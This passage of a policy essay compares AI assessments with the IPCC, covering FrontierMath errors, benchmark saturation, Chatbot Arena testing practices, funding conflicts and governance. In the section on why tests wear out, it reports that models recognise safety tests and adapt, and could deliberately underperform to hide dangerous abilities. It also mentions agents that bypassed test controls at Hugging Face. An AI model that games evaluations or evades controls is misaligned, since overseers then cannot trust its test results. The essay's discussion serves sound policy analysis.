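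A model that solved a problem got no credit if the answer key was wrong, so the old scores were too low. GPT-5 was credited with 25 per cent of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, or 75 problems. If all 75 were among the 172 sound ones, and the faulty problems were no harder than the rest, GPT-5 would have scored about 44 per cent on a corrected test. The correction could therefore account for up to 19 points of the 63-point difference between the scores in the two reports.

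The errors also affect the forecasts. On the original problems, even a perfect mathematician might have scored only 57 per cent (172 out of 300), so 75 per cent may have been out of reach for anyone. In October 2025, Epoch AI published a newsletter titled "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models". By then, 57 per cent of the problems had been solved at least once, the same share that later proved sound. This may be a coincidence, but errors in the answer key probably explain some of the models' apparent limit.

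A smaller doubt is which problems the forecasts covered. Bengio and colleagues call them "undergraduate-level", which could mean all of Tiers 1–3 or only the easier ones. If it means only the easier ones, AI probably beat the forecasts by even more.

The source of the 88 per cent is also unclear. The UN chart attributes it to Tiers 1–3, and its two captions give end dates of April and May 2026, both before the corrected set existed. But a score of 88 per cent on the uncorrected set is implausible, because so many answers in the key were wrong. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on the corrected Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4, so the Panel may have used the Tier 4 figure by mistake. The difference is trivial, but a version number beside the score would have removed the doubt.

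| Model | Score | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | About 25% | Tiers 1–3, original |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% | Tiers 1–3, corrected |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Tier 4, original |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Tier 4, corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Tier 4 |

The Tier 4 score for GPT-5.2 Pro, from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, was itself a large jump over the previous record of 19 per cent. The latest score is the 98 per cent in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On a set of about 40 problems, that means missing one. (OpenAI also paid for the benchmark.)

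FrontierMath can now show very little more progress. In September Epoch AI announced a successor, FrontierMath Erdős, with 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, and a computer can check the proof. Unsolved problems have no answers to leak, but each problem loses that advantage once it is solved. Scores on the new problems also can't extend the original FrontierMath series.

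### Why the tests wear out

FrontierMath went from under 2 per cent to nearly full marks in about two years. To find out how common this is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks. They drew candidates from 61 documents by large AI developers and from widely cited papers, and added others to fill gaps. For each benchmark they compared the best model's score with the fifth-best:

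R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the leading models is small compared with the chance variation in their scores. Suppose the best model scores 95 per cent on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 92 per cent. The standard error is about 7.8 points, so R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which counts as "high" in the study.

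On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share was 42.9 per cent among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 per cent among those more than five years old, though this difference was not statistically significant. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open answers. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer.

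The headline figure of nearly half depends on a debatable choice. To stop a few very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 400 questions counted as having 20. If all 400 counted, the index in the example would fall from 0.86 to 0.05, which is "low". When they used the full numbers, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same band. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more worn out than of how many are worn out.

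Akhtar and colleagues also found less saturation in larger tests. This follows partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Using larger tests is still sensible, because they can separate models that smaller ones can't.

Saturation can also mean that a benchmark has served its purpose, because it measures a skill well and every leading model has mastered that skill. But the index measures only how close the scores are, so five models that all scored around 30 per cent would also get a high value.

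Leaked answers are a different problem, because they raise scores without improving ability. Test designers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent leaks. In the study, private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only 4 of the 60 were private, so the evidence is weak. The likely explanation is that keeping questions private stops a model from memorising the answers but doesn't stop its developer from training it on very similar questions.

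Safety researchers worry most that models can recognise a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. The United Nations report adds that a model could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly, either because people told it to or by its own choice. OpenAI has since said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to *AI safety* on the news site AIAIAI.FYI. Adding questions or keeping them secret wouldn't help, because the fault is in how the model responds to being tested.

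These faults don't cancel out. Saturation hides progress, leaked answers exaggerate it, and test recognition can distort a result in either direction. Thermometers have plenty of faults too, but the air's temperature doesn't depend on whether someone has measured it before or is measuring it now. Their closest equivalent to saturation is that mercury freezes at about −39°C, so weather stations in colder places have long used alcohol instead.

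### Faster ways to publish

A full yearly edition of the Safety Report gets the most checking. Outside specialists read early drafts. The international advisory panel then comments on a complete draft, as do a group of senior scientists and representatives of companies and civil society. This takes months, and readers then wait a year for the next edition.

The Key Updates of 2025 shortened that wait. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced the first one in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, nine months after the original report. In that time, an ability that doubles every 4.6 months would have grown almost fourfold. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with published plans for managing frontier risks, more than double the number at the start of the year. Governments would otherwise have waited another ten weeks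 for that count. But a short update can cover only a few subjects, and the lead writers had to produce both updates while preparing the next full report.

The UN Panel's thematic briefs are narrower still. Its September brief appeared soon after the break-in at Hugging Face and identified weaknesses in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and training, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). A government could act on these findings, but experts who write so soon after an event have few independent studies to assess, and they may neglect problems that develop slowly if they choose their subjects from the news.

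The Panel also saves time by not requiring every member to endorse every point. Its July report represents a "broad consensus", which let 40 people from very different countries publish within four months. But a minister can't tell whether all 40 agree with a particular sentence or only 25. Governments don't approve the text either, so they can disown it more easily than an IPCC summary.

Live databases are the fastest option, but their figures can still be wrong. In April 2026, two months before the correction, Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) showed scores on the original 300 problems. Slower review hadn't caught the errors either. Bengio and colleagues had used scores from the same problems and noted that more than 60 mathematicians had vetted the problems. Epoch AI found the errors only when it rechecked the problems individually.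 It could then replace the scores online, but the February report still contains the 25 per cent figure.

Scenarios go out of date more slowly because they don't depend on a single number. Bengio and colleagues included four from the OECD for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible, which makes agreement easier but doesn't give a minister much help deciding which one to plan for.

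Even so, later evidence can count against a scenario. In the "stalls" scenario, AI systems in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours, but METR's latest results already put the time horizon for software tasks at about a working week. In the "continues" scenario, AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month. If the software time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from a week to a month in about eight months, well before 2030. That scenario also requires systems that learn on the job and handle some physical work, so a longer time horizon alone wouldn't fulfil it.

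### Findings that outlast the numbers

An assessment doesn't need to include the latest scores if a database can supply them, and its more valuable findings may change slowly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent on complex tasks, although the programmers believed the tools were making them faster. That figure is for tools from early 2025 and is probably out of date, but the warning that people misjudge how much AI helps them is still useful to anyone reading a company's staff survey.

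Ten months after the February report, its findings have fared as follows.

| Finding in February 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test scores overstate how useful AI is in real work | Held up: none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for employees in November |
| Models increasingly recognise tests | Held up: OpenAI has since reported the same trend |
| Developers keep important safety information private | Held up: the UN Panel agreed in July |
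| AI works less well in languages with little text online | Held up: the UN Panel's November brief agreed |
| AI can't reliably avoid false statements or do housework | Held up as of July, when the UN Panel still listed factual accuracy and physical systems as weaknesses |
| The length of software tasks doubles about every seven months | Overtaken: METR's latest figure is 3.6 months |
| AI can't carry out multi-day projects on its own | Overtaken for well-defined software tasks |
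| AI can't solve mathematical problems that need new insight | Overtaken: GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis |

The findings about measurement and disclosure have all lasted, while the growth rate and two of the limits on ability have not. This supports the reply less strongly than it seems to, because some findings last by being too vague to be proved wrong. Tests will probably always overstate usefulness to some extent, but a figure like "about 25 per cent" can be wrong within weeks. A more useful finding would say how much tests overstate usefulness and for what kind of work, and it would need regular updating too.

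Judgements that are expected to change slowly can also depend on fast-changing numbers. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. By September, Bengio said that the Hugging Face incident had combined the conditions for it. The incident leaves the earlier judgement in serious doubt, though it doesn't refute it, since nobody permanently lost control of anything. A government that had treated the judgement as safe to rely on until the next edition would have been badly misled. Assessors could reduce this danger by stating, next to each such judgement, which test result or incident would make them withdraw it.

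## Who gains or loses from AI figures, and can publishing them do harm?

Almost any AI test result that an assessor might cite affects somebody's income, as climate findings did. The companies with the most to lose from climate findings were among the richest in the world. They could pay people to cast doubt on the temperature record, but they did not own the instruments that produced it. AI companies build the systems that researchers want to measure, often run the tests themselves, and sell more when the scores are high. Publishing an AI trend might also speed it up, a worry that hardly exists for climate data.

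### Exxon's own projections

Exxon's scientists projected global warming about as well as anyone else. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal company documents and 72 scientific papers that company scientists had written or co-written. Seven of the internal documents and five of the papers contained a total of 16 temperature projections. Exxon's scientists had built or run the model themselves for 12 of the 16.

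The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed. Ten of the 16 (63 per cent) agreed with the observations within the margin of error. Some documents gave separate projections for high and low emissions, and if each graph or table counts only once, ten of 12 (83 per cent) agreed. Four of the six that missed underestimated the warming. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, plus or minus 0.04°C, about the same as independent scientists were projecting.

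Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of a forecast of no warming)

If a projection is typically wrong by 0.1°C and a forecast of no warming is typically wrong by 0.4°C, the projection scores 75 per cent. The 16 projections averaged 67 per cent. The three that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

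In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people lacked "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions", although the company's own scientists had been making such predictions for about two decades.

The study also has interests behind it. Two of its three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and Supran and colleagues received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has publicly criticised Exxon. The study covers only public documents, which may not be typical. But those documents and the temperature data are available to everyone, so Exxon could redo the calculations if it thought they were wrong.

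### Which way do AI companies' interests point?

Oil companies nearly always benefited from doubt about climate change, so readers knew which way to correct for their interests. It is harder to know which way to correct for an AI company's interests, because the same result can both help and hurt it. A high score on software tasks helps to sell a model, but it may also alarm a regulator. A finding that a model can break into computers reveals a safety problem, but it also advertises the model's ability.

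More money depends on AI figures since Anthropic's share offering. The company sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion based on the first day's trading. A test result that moved the share price by 1 per cent would therefore change the company's value by about $17.5 billion.

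Two weeks earlier, METR had published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Some investors would take that as a sign of better products to come, and others as a reason to expect regulation. There is no sign that the offering influenced METR, but many more people now stand to gain or lose money depending on how investors interpret such findings. Securities law works against any resulting bias, since a listed company can face penalties for misleading its investors.

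### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the best-documented case of a company paying for a test that its own model then took. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). In January a contractor complained online that mathematicians who had written problems for the test had not known about the funding.

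Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the contract with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It requested this before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract let Epoch AI tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them never heard this.

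OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems. Nobody has shown that it broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that a hold-out set "unseen" by OpenAI allowed independent verification. But staff were still finalising that set, so nobody could have used it to check the December score. OpenAI would also receive the questions in it, though not the solutions.

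The hold-out set has only 50 problems, so it can expose only a large difference. Suppose a model can honestly solve 25 per cent of such problems. The standard error of its score on 50 of them is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) = 0.061, or about 6 points

The model's score could range from about 13 to 37 per cent by chance alone. So if a model scored 25 per cent on the problems OpenAI had seen and 15 per cent on the others, the gap might be luck.

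Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. OpenAI also commissioned the next, harder set of problems, Tier 4, but Epoch AI kept a larger share of it in a private hold-out set: 20 of the 50 problems, compared with 50 of the first 300.

OpenAI has remained a customer of Epoch AI, which lists a FrontierMath "data audit" in 2026 among its recent work for the company. This was presumably the review that led Epoch AI to correct or remove 42 per cent of the problems. The corrections raised rivals' scores as well as OpenAI's, and the wrong answers needed correcting regardless of who paid.

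A measurement can be sound even when an interested party helps pay for it. Berkeley Earth accepted Koch funding and still confirmed the warming, and anyone who suspected its donors of influencing the result could download the station records. Most people who suspect that OpenAI influenced FrontierMath have to trust Epoch AI, because the problems are private.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then calculates scores from which readers can predict how often one model will beat another:

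chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

A should win about 64 per cent of the time with a lead of 100 points, and about 52 per cent with a lead of 17.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies entered several unnamed versions of a model at once, saw the scores in private and published only the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March.

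Entering several models and reporting only the best score can raise that score by luck alone. Suppose a company enters 27 identical models, and chance gives each score a standard error of 10 points. The best of the 27 scores will on average be about 20 points above their true score. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

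Arena, which runs the ranking, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can benefit from luck by publishing only the highest of several noisy scores.

Arena is more persuasive about the size of the effect. It estimates that 50 private tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as people vote on the released model. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but Arena says those gains depend on a spread of scores the researchers chose themselves. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, so neither figure deserves much trust.

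If the versions really differ, choosing the best is partly skill, and Arena considers this a useful service. But the version that wins the most votes may not be the one that customers get. In a statement about Llama 4, reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had entered a version customised to please human voters. The operators had to add the downloadable version separately.

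Companies can also train their models on data from the votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard differs from the Arena because it uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues say the two correlate at 98.6 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that a developer could train a model to rank higher without making it better, though it doesn't show that any has done so.

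Part of the dispute was over which models count as open. Arena complained that the study put open models at under 9 per cent of the contests when the true figure was 40.9 per cent. But the study counted fully open models (8.9 per cent) separately from those whose developers release only the finished model (29.7 per cent). The two categories add up to 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's figure.

Both sides had something to gain, since many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and Arena needs the big developers' cooperation. Arena says its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could use them. It also promised to say explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests the old rules were unclear.

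Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows private tests of several versions of a model. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model, and it keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score permanently, but it still gives those scores only to the developer.

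### Who pays Epoch AI and METR?

Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has given it about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. METR has a wider range of donors and stricter rules about AI companies.

| | Epoch AI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Main income | Grants, mostly from Coefficient Giving | Donations from foundations, funds and individuals |
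| Money from AI companies | Yes, for work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others | None |
| Other ties | Owns some chip and AI shares | Uses companies' models free of charge |
| Published safeguards | Editorial independence; disclosure of sponsors and their access to data | Refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies; discloses conflicts it can't remove |

Epoch AI also works for investors, including Bridgewater and an arm of Sequoia. It says it wants full editorial control over anything it publishes, and it charges at least what an industry consultant would, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. Its shares in chip companies are harder to defend. Epoch AI says they will pay off in the futures where its work matters most, but it publishes growth figures for AI chips and would look more independent without the shares. It doesn't say how much it owns, so readers can't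 tell whether the holding is trivial.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it would consider donations from individual employees of AI companies, though not senior decision-makers, if these donations made up less than half of its funding. She admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses all such donations, but it still makes "significant" use of free access to the companies' models, and its tests would cost much more without that access.

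Anthropic's new wealth will test these rules. Its co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their fortunes to charity, and grant-makers such as Coefficient Giving may manage some of the money. The company has also committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits, according to The Next Web. METR can easily refuse a cheque from an Anthropic engineer, but it will have more trouble with the pooled funds it accepts, because they combine money from many donors.

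METR and Epoch AI are also less separate than they look. METR hired Epoch AI in 2025 to build a software benchmark. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who helped develop the Epoch Capabilities Index, now works at METR. METR used a version of that index to measure Anthropic's acceleration. Researchers from Google DeepMind also helped develop the index, which ranks Google's models.

None of this shows that the figures are wrong. METR itself has warned that its time horizons may be too high, which an organisation that only wanted a dramatic chart would not do. But most of the people who pay for AI trend data either hope to profit from fast progress or worry about it, so both groups have reason to find fast progress interesting. Climate science had wealthy sceptics who wanted the opposite answer and paid to look for it, and AI measurement could benefit from similar funders.

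### Can a published trend speed AI up?

Measuring carbon dioxide doesn't add any to the air. At most, climate research can help emitters a little at the margins. In the early 1990s, researchers at Exxon's Canadian affiliate studied how warming might make it cheaper to drill in the Arctic. With AI, the worry is more serious, and the argument has four steps:

1. A published figure tells investors or rival companies something they didn't know.
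2. They spend more, hurry, or copy a method that works.
3. AI advances faster than it otherwise would have.
4. The lost time for making AI safe costs more than the public gains from the figure.

Published figures reach investors. Epoch AI lists investment first among the decisions for which it says its data are crucial, and investment firms pay for its research. Companies also respond to published scores, which is why Meta tested 27 versions of a chatbot. It is much less clear whether trend charts attract investment that would not have happened otherwise. Investors can also see AI companies' sales and use the products themselves, and nobody has separated the effect of the charts from the effect of this other evidence.

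There is better evidence that the tests themselves help developers. When Arena tests an unreleased model, it gives the developer users' conversations to help improve the model. OpenAI presumably paid for 300 hard mathematics problems because they were useful to it. A new set of problems gives a developer much more to work with than a graph of past scores does. Epoch AI says that many of its projects, including its studies of what limits the growth of training runs, may advance AI, but it chooses them anyway because it thinks the gain in public understanding matters more.

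A description of a productive method could help a rival most of all. Anthropic gave this reason for the redactions in METR's November assessment, telling METR that they removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing the information.

The reason for the redactions is plausible. If AI agents had made one kind of experiment ten times faster and another no faster at all, a rival who learned this would know where to start automating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive counted. Anthropic did let METR publish the main conclusion, that AI was probably causing most of the speed-up. A rival deciding whether to automate its own research might find that conclusion more useful than any of the details.

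The evidence on whether such knowledge makes a race more dangerous is mostly theoretical so far. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled competing AI teams and found that the danger grew as teams learned more about each other's abilities. A team that knows it is just behind may skimp on safety to catch up. (Shulman later gave Epoch AI $100,000.) Later work with similar models found this effect only in races where a little extra effort almost decides who wins. In less decisive races, keeping abilities secret was no safer and sometimes more dangerous. Nobody knows which kind of race AI companies are in.

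People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether publishing is harmful on balance. In 2023, before Open Philanthropy offered grants for new tests of language models, one of its staff asked 47 senior people in the field whether the plan would do more harm than good. Thirty replied, and 25 of them were positive. These are opinions from a hand-picked group, but its members had more reason than most to fear faster progress. Some also argue that a delay now might only postpone progress, because chips and ideas would accumulate in the meantime and progress would then come in a bigger jump.

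### What does secrecy hide, and from whom?

The usual reply to the argument is that AI companies already know the trends. Epoch AI says that without publication, most information about AI would stay with a few people working closely on the technology, while everyone else would get a "limited and delayed view". An AI company knows its own training compute exactly and learns about its rivals by hiring their staff, buying from the same suppliers and using their products. An estimate of GPT-4's compute that may be wrong by a factor of 31 gives such a company little useful information, but it may be the best figure available to a minister or a journalist.

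This reply works well for totals, scores and growth rates, but not for discoveries that a company's rivals have not yet made, where Anthropic's objection is strongest. It is also weaker for small companies and foreign governments that have no inside sources. Requiring all large developers to publish the same totals at the same time would partly solve the problem, because no company would give up information alone. But the leaders would still reveal more than their followers, and companies outside the law's jurisdiction would reveal nothing.

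The harm from secrecy is easier to document than the harm from publishing. For example, METR judged that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rivals would have learned very little from that judgement, but legislators, who could have used it, had to wait until November to read it.

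## Which parts of the IPCC's procedure could an AI assessment adopt?

Legislators are more likely to act on a finding like METR's if it reaches them through a process they trust. The IPCC's procedure has many separate parts, and an AI assessment could adopt some without the rest. For example, it could publish its reviewers' comments with little extra work. Letting governments approve every line of a summary would be a much bigger step, because the scientists would then share control of the text.

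### Should governments approve the text?

The people who write the two AI assessments decide what goes into them. The United Nations report of July 2026 states that the UN Panel "exercised full discretion" over its content. Governments received the report on the same day as the public, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

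Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc wanted governments to have a limited way to guide how the Panel was run, while richer countries opposed giving them any. Governments also failed to agree on detailed working rules, so the Panel has to write its own. At the IPCC, member governments set the rules.

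The fullest case for giving governments more say is *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which followed a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University. It recommends that the UN write its report jointly with governments, as the IPCC does. Officials who have worked through a text with scientists are more likely to accept its findings, and they meet each other again in later negotiations. Pouget's *The Science of AI Is Too Important* is blunter, calling scientific independence "often a recipe for political irrelevance".

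Pouget and colleagues also warned against a UN process run by scientists alone, which they thought might dilute the material on AI risks and still lack governments' backing. A year later, the UN set up a very similar process.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives the case against approval. Experts at the workshop behind the paper liked the way the IPCC draws on many groups' models, but noted that its need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. Governments removed the income graphs from the 2014 summary, for example. The experts also said IPCC reports had tended to understate how fast the climate was changing. The evidence for this is more mixed, since Galiani and colleagues found that the summaries lean slightly towards more severe outcomes.

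With AI, the pressure would come from fewer places and might be stronger. The United States dominates AI computing and is already leaving the IPCC. If every government had to approve every line, American delegates could delay any sentence that worried American companies. The current arrangement prevents this by not requiring approval, but it also gives up the IPCC's main source of influence over reluctant governments, which is that they have agreed to the text.

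Government approval would also take time, and even six months would be long in AI. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months would roughly triple between the scientists' draft and the approved text.

Several arrangements fall between full approval and no approval. The table includes the IPCC's equivalent for biodiversity (IPBES) and the UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR).

| Body | What governments do with the text |
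|---|---|
| IPCC | Approve the summary line by line |
| IPBES | Approve the summary, usually in less detail |
| UNSCEAR | Supply data and review drafts, but do not approve them |
| Safety Report | Nominate advisers, who comment on the draft |
| UN Panel | Receive the finished report |

Before the UN made its decision, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested another compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Independent experts would write a report each year, and a council of 40 elected governments would approve it by a two-thirds vote. The council could also amend the text by the same majority, and any member could add a footnote recording its dissent.

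With 40 members, changing a sentence would take 27 votes, so no single government could block a sentence. But 27 governments could overrule the scientists, which IPCC delegates can't do. Fourteen could also stop the whole report.

Letting governments record objections in footnotes is the better half of the plan. A government that objects to one finding in a footnote has in effect let the others stand, and nobody has to wait for it to change its mind. Similarly, the interim Safety Report of 2024 was published even though Ireland's representative recorded a concern that its tone was "excessively negative".

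Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports to avoid the choice. Governments would help write a broad UN report over several years, while independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Today independent scientists write two yearly reports, one that Bengio leads and one that he co-chairs, but there is no slower report that governments have agreed to.

Governments could approve only the parts that change slowly, such as definitions and counting rules, and leave the figures to the scientists. A delegate who had agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident would find it harder to later dispute the number of incidents.

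### Can AI researchers reach a consensus?

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the 2025 Safety Report, thinks AI has many bodies that produce evidence and at least one good one that summarises it, but none that forms a scientific consensus. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, written before the UN Panel existed, proposes that the leading AI research conference do this. IPCC authors reach agreement by meeting repeatedly and arguing, without a vote. NeurIPS, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, could set up a standing group that works the same way. It could also survey researchers before and after public debates to see whether anyone had changed their mind.

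The surveys would be cheap and useful. NeurIPS is a more doubtful choice of host, because it depends heavily on AI companies for funding and many of their employees attend. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. But applying such rules would be harder here, because a reviewer with a conflict can pass one paper to someone else, whereas AI companies' employees have a stake in almost every question about AI policy.

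The UN Panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the Panel's first report played down disagreements. The report did not explain how members settled disputes or how many of them had to agree before the Panel called something a consensus. Dignum is hardly hostile to the Panel, having sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

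Smoothing over disagreement matters most for extreme risks, where Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

A single estimate can't show how experts are split. Suppose eight of ten experts put a danger at 1 per cent and the other two put it at 30 per cent. The median is 1 per cent and the mean is 6.8 per cent, but a minister given either figure alone wouldn't know that two of the experts think the danger is far greater than the rest do. Bommasani reports a similar criticism of the IPCC, that IPCC authors find it easiest to agree on expected outcomes with numerical estimates and so may play down extreme possibilities that policymakers also need to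 know about. The 2007 sea-level range, for example, left out faster ice flow.

The IPCC's confidence scale would help an AI assessment, which could adopt it without asking any government. In 2025, companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. An assessor could grade the claim that the models do help as "low confidence", because the evidence was limited and experts disagreed, and then describe the competing views. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to use graded language of this kind and to publish summaries of its meetings and its replies to expert comments.

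Their request about conflicts of interest goes further than the IPCC, where a committee reviews declarations of interests in confidence. The UN requires Panel members to disclose their interests, but the July report included no individual declarations, and four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. That would suit AI better than confidential review, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies being assessed.

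### The case against any IPCC for AI

After the Bletchley summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, argued that governments should not copy the IPCC at all. CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* repeats three criticisms of the IPCC: that its reports are too pessimistic, that its scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill its author teams with allies. CEI also feared that companies might eventually need an AI panel's approval before selling their models.

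Some people in the industry supported the idea. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) called for a body inspired by the IPCC. Their co-authors included Dario Amodei and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. When Schmidt repeated the call at a forum in Washington, James Broughel of CEI restated the objections in *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*.

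The charge of pessimism has some truth, since Galiani and colleagues found a slight lean in that direction. That is a reason to edit the summaries more carefully, but not a good one for leaving them out.

The charge of conformity is stronger for AI than for climate. Bengio has a leading role in both assessments, and Tucker and colleagues note that the UN Panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They don't doubt anyone's integrity, but they can't tell whether the Panel chose its priorities because of the evidence or because of who its members were. It would help if the two assessments had different leaders and each team published how it picked its subjects.

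Governments would find it hard to pack the UN Panel. The General Assembly appoints the members from a list that the Secretary-General draws up after an open call, and no more than two members, or 5 per cent of the Panel, can share a nationality or an employer.

Neither AI assessment has the power to approve models, and the IPCC has not gained a similar power over emissions in 38 years. People who want an international body with the power to stop AI development usually propose a separate one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would give that power to a network of government AI safety institutes under a new treaty. An assessment could still be used to justify such a treaty, which may be CEI's deeper worry, but so could any other evidence that AI is dangerous.

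CEI's argument also does not address where ministers would get their summaries without a panel. They would rely more on companies and campaign groups, whose authors face less outside review and have stronger reasons to favor one side.

### What the two reports leave out

The UN Panel is not allowed to assess military AI, because the final text of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits its activities to "the non-military domain". This is stricter than a June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), which stated only that the resolution itself focused on non-military AI. Another resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military AI and excludes civilian AI.

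Excluding military uses probably made the Panel easier to agree on, since few governments want outsiders examining their weapons. But the same model can break into a company's computers or an enemy's. The Panel could write about the OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face, but an army's use of those agents would be outside its remit. Military secrecy is less of a problem for climate scientists, because armed forces' emissions still reach the air measured at Mauna Loa, even though many governments report them incompletely.

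The Safety Report has narrowed its scope to emerging risks. Pouget and colleagues argue that a narrow report is quicker to write and gives people less to argue about. But they also point out that many countries care more about sharing in AI's benefits than about risks at the frontier, and may ignore a report that hardly mentions their concerns.

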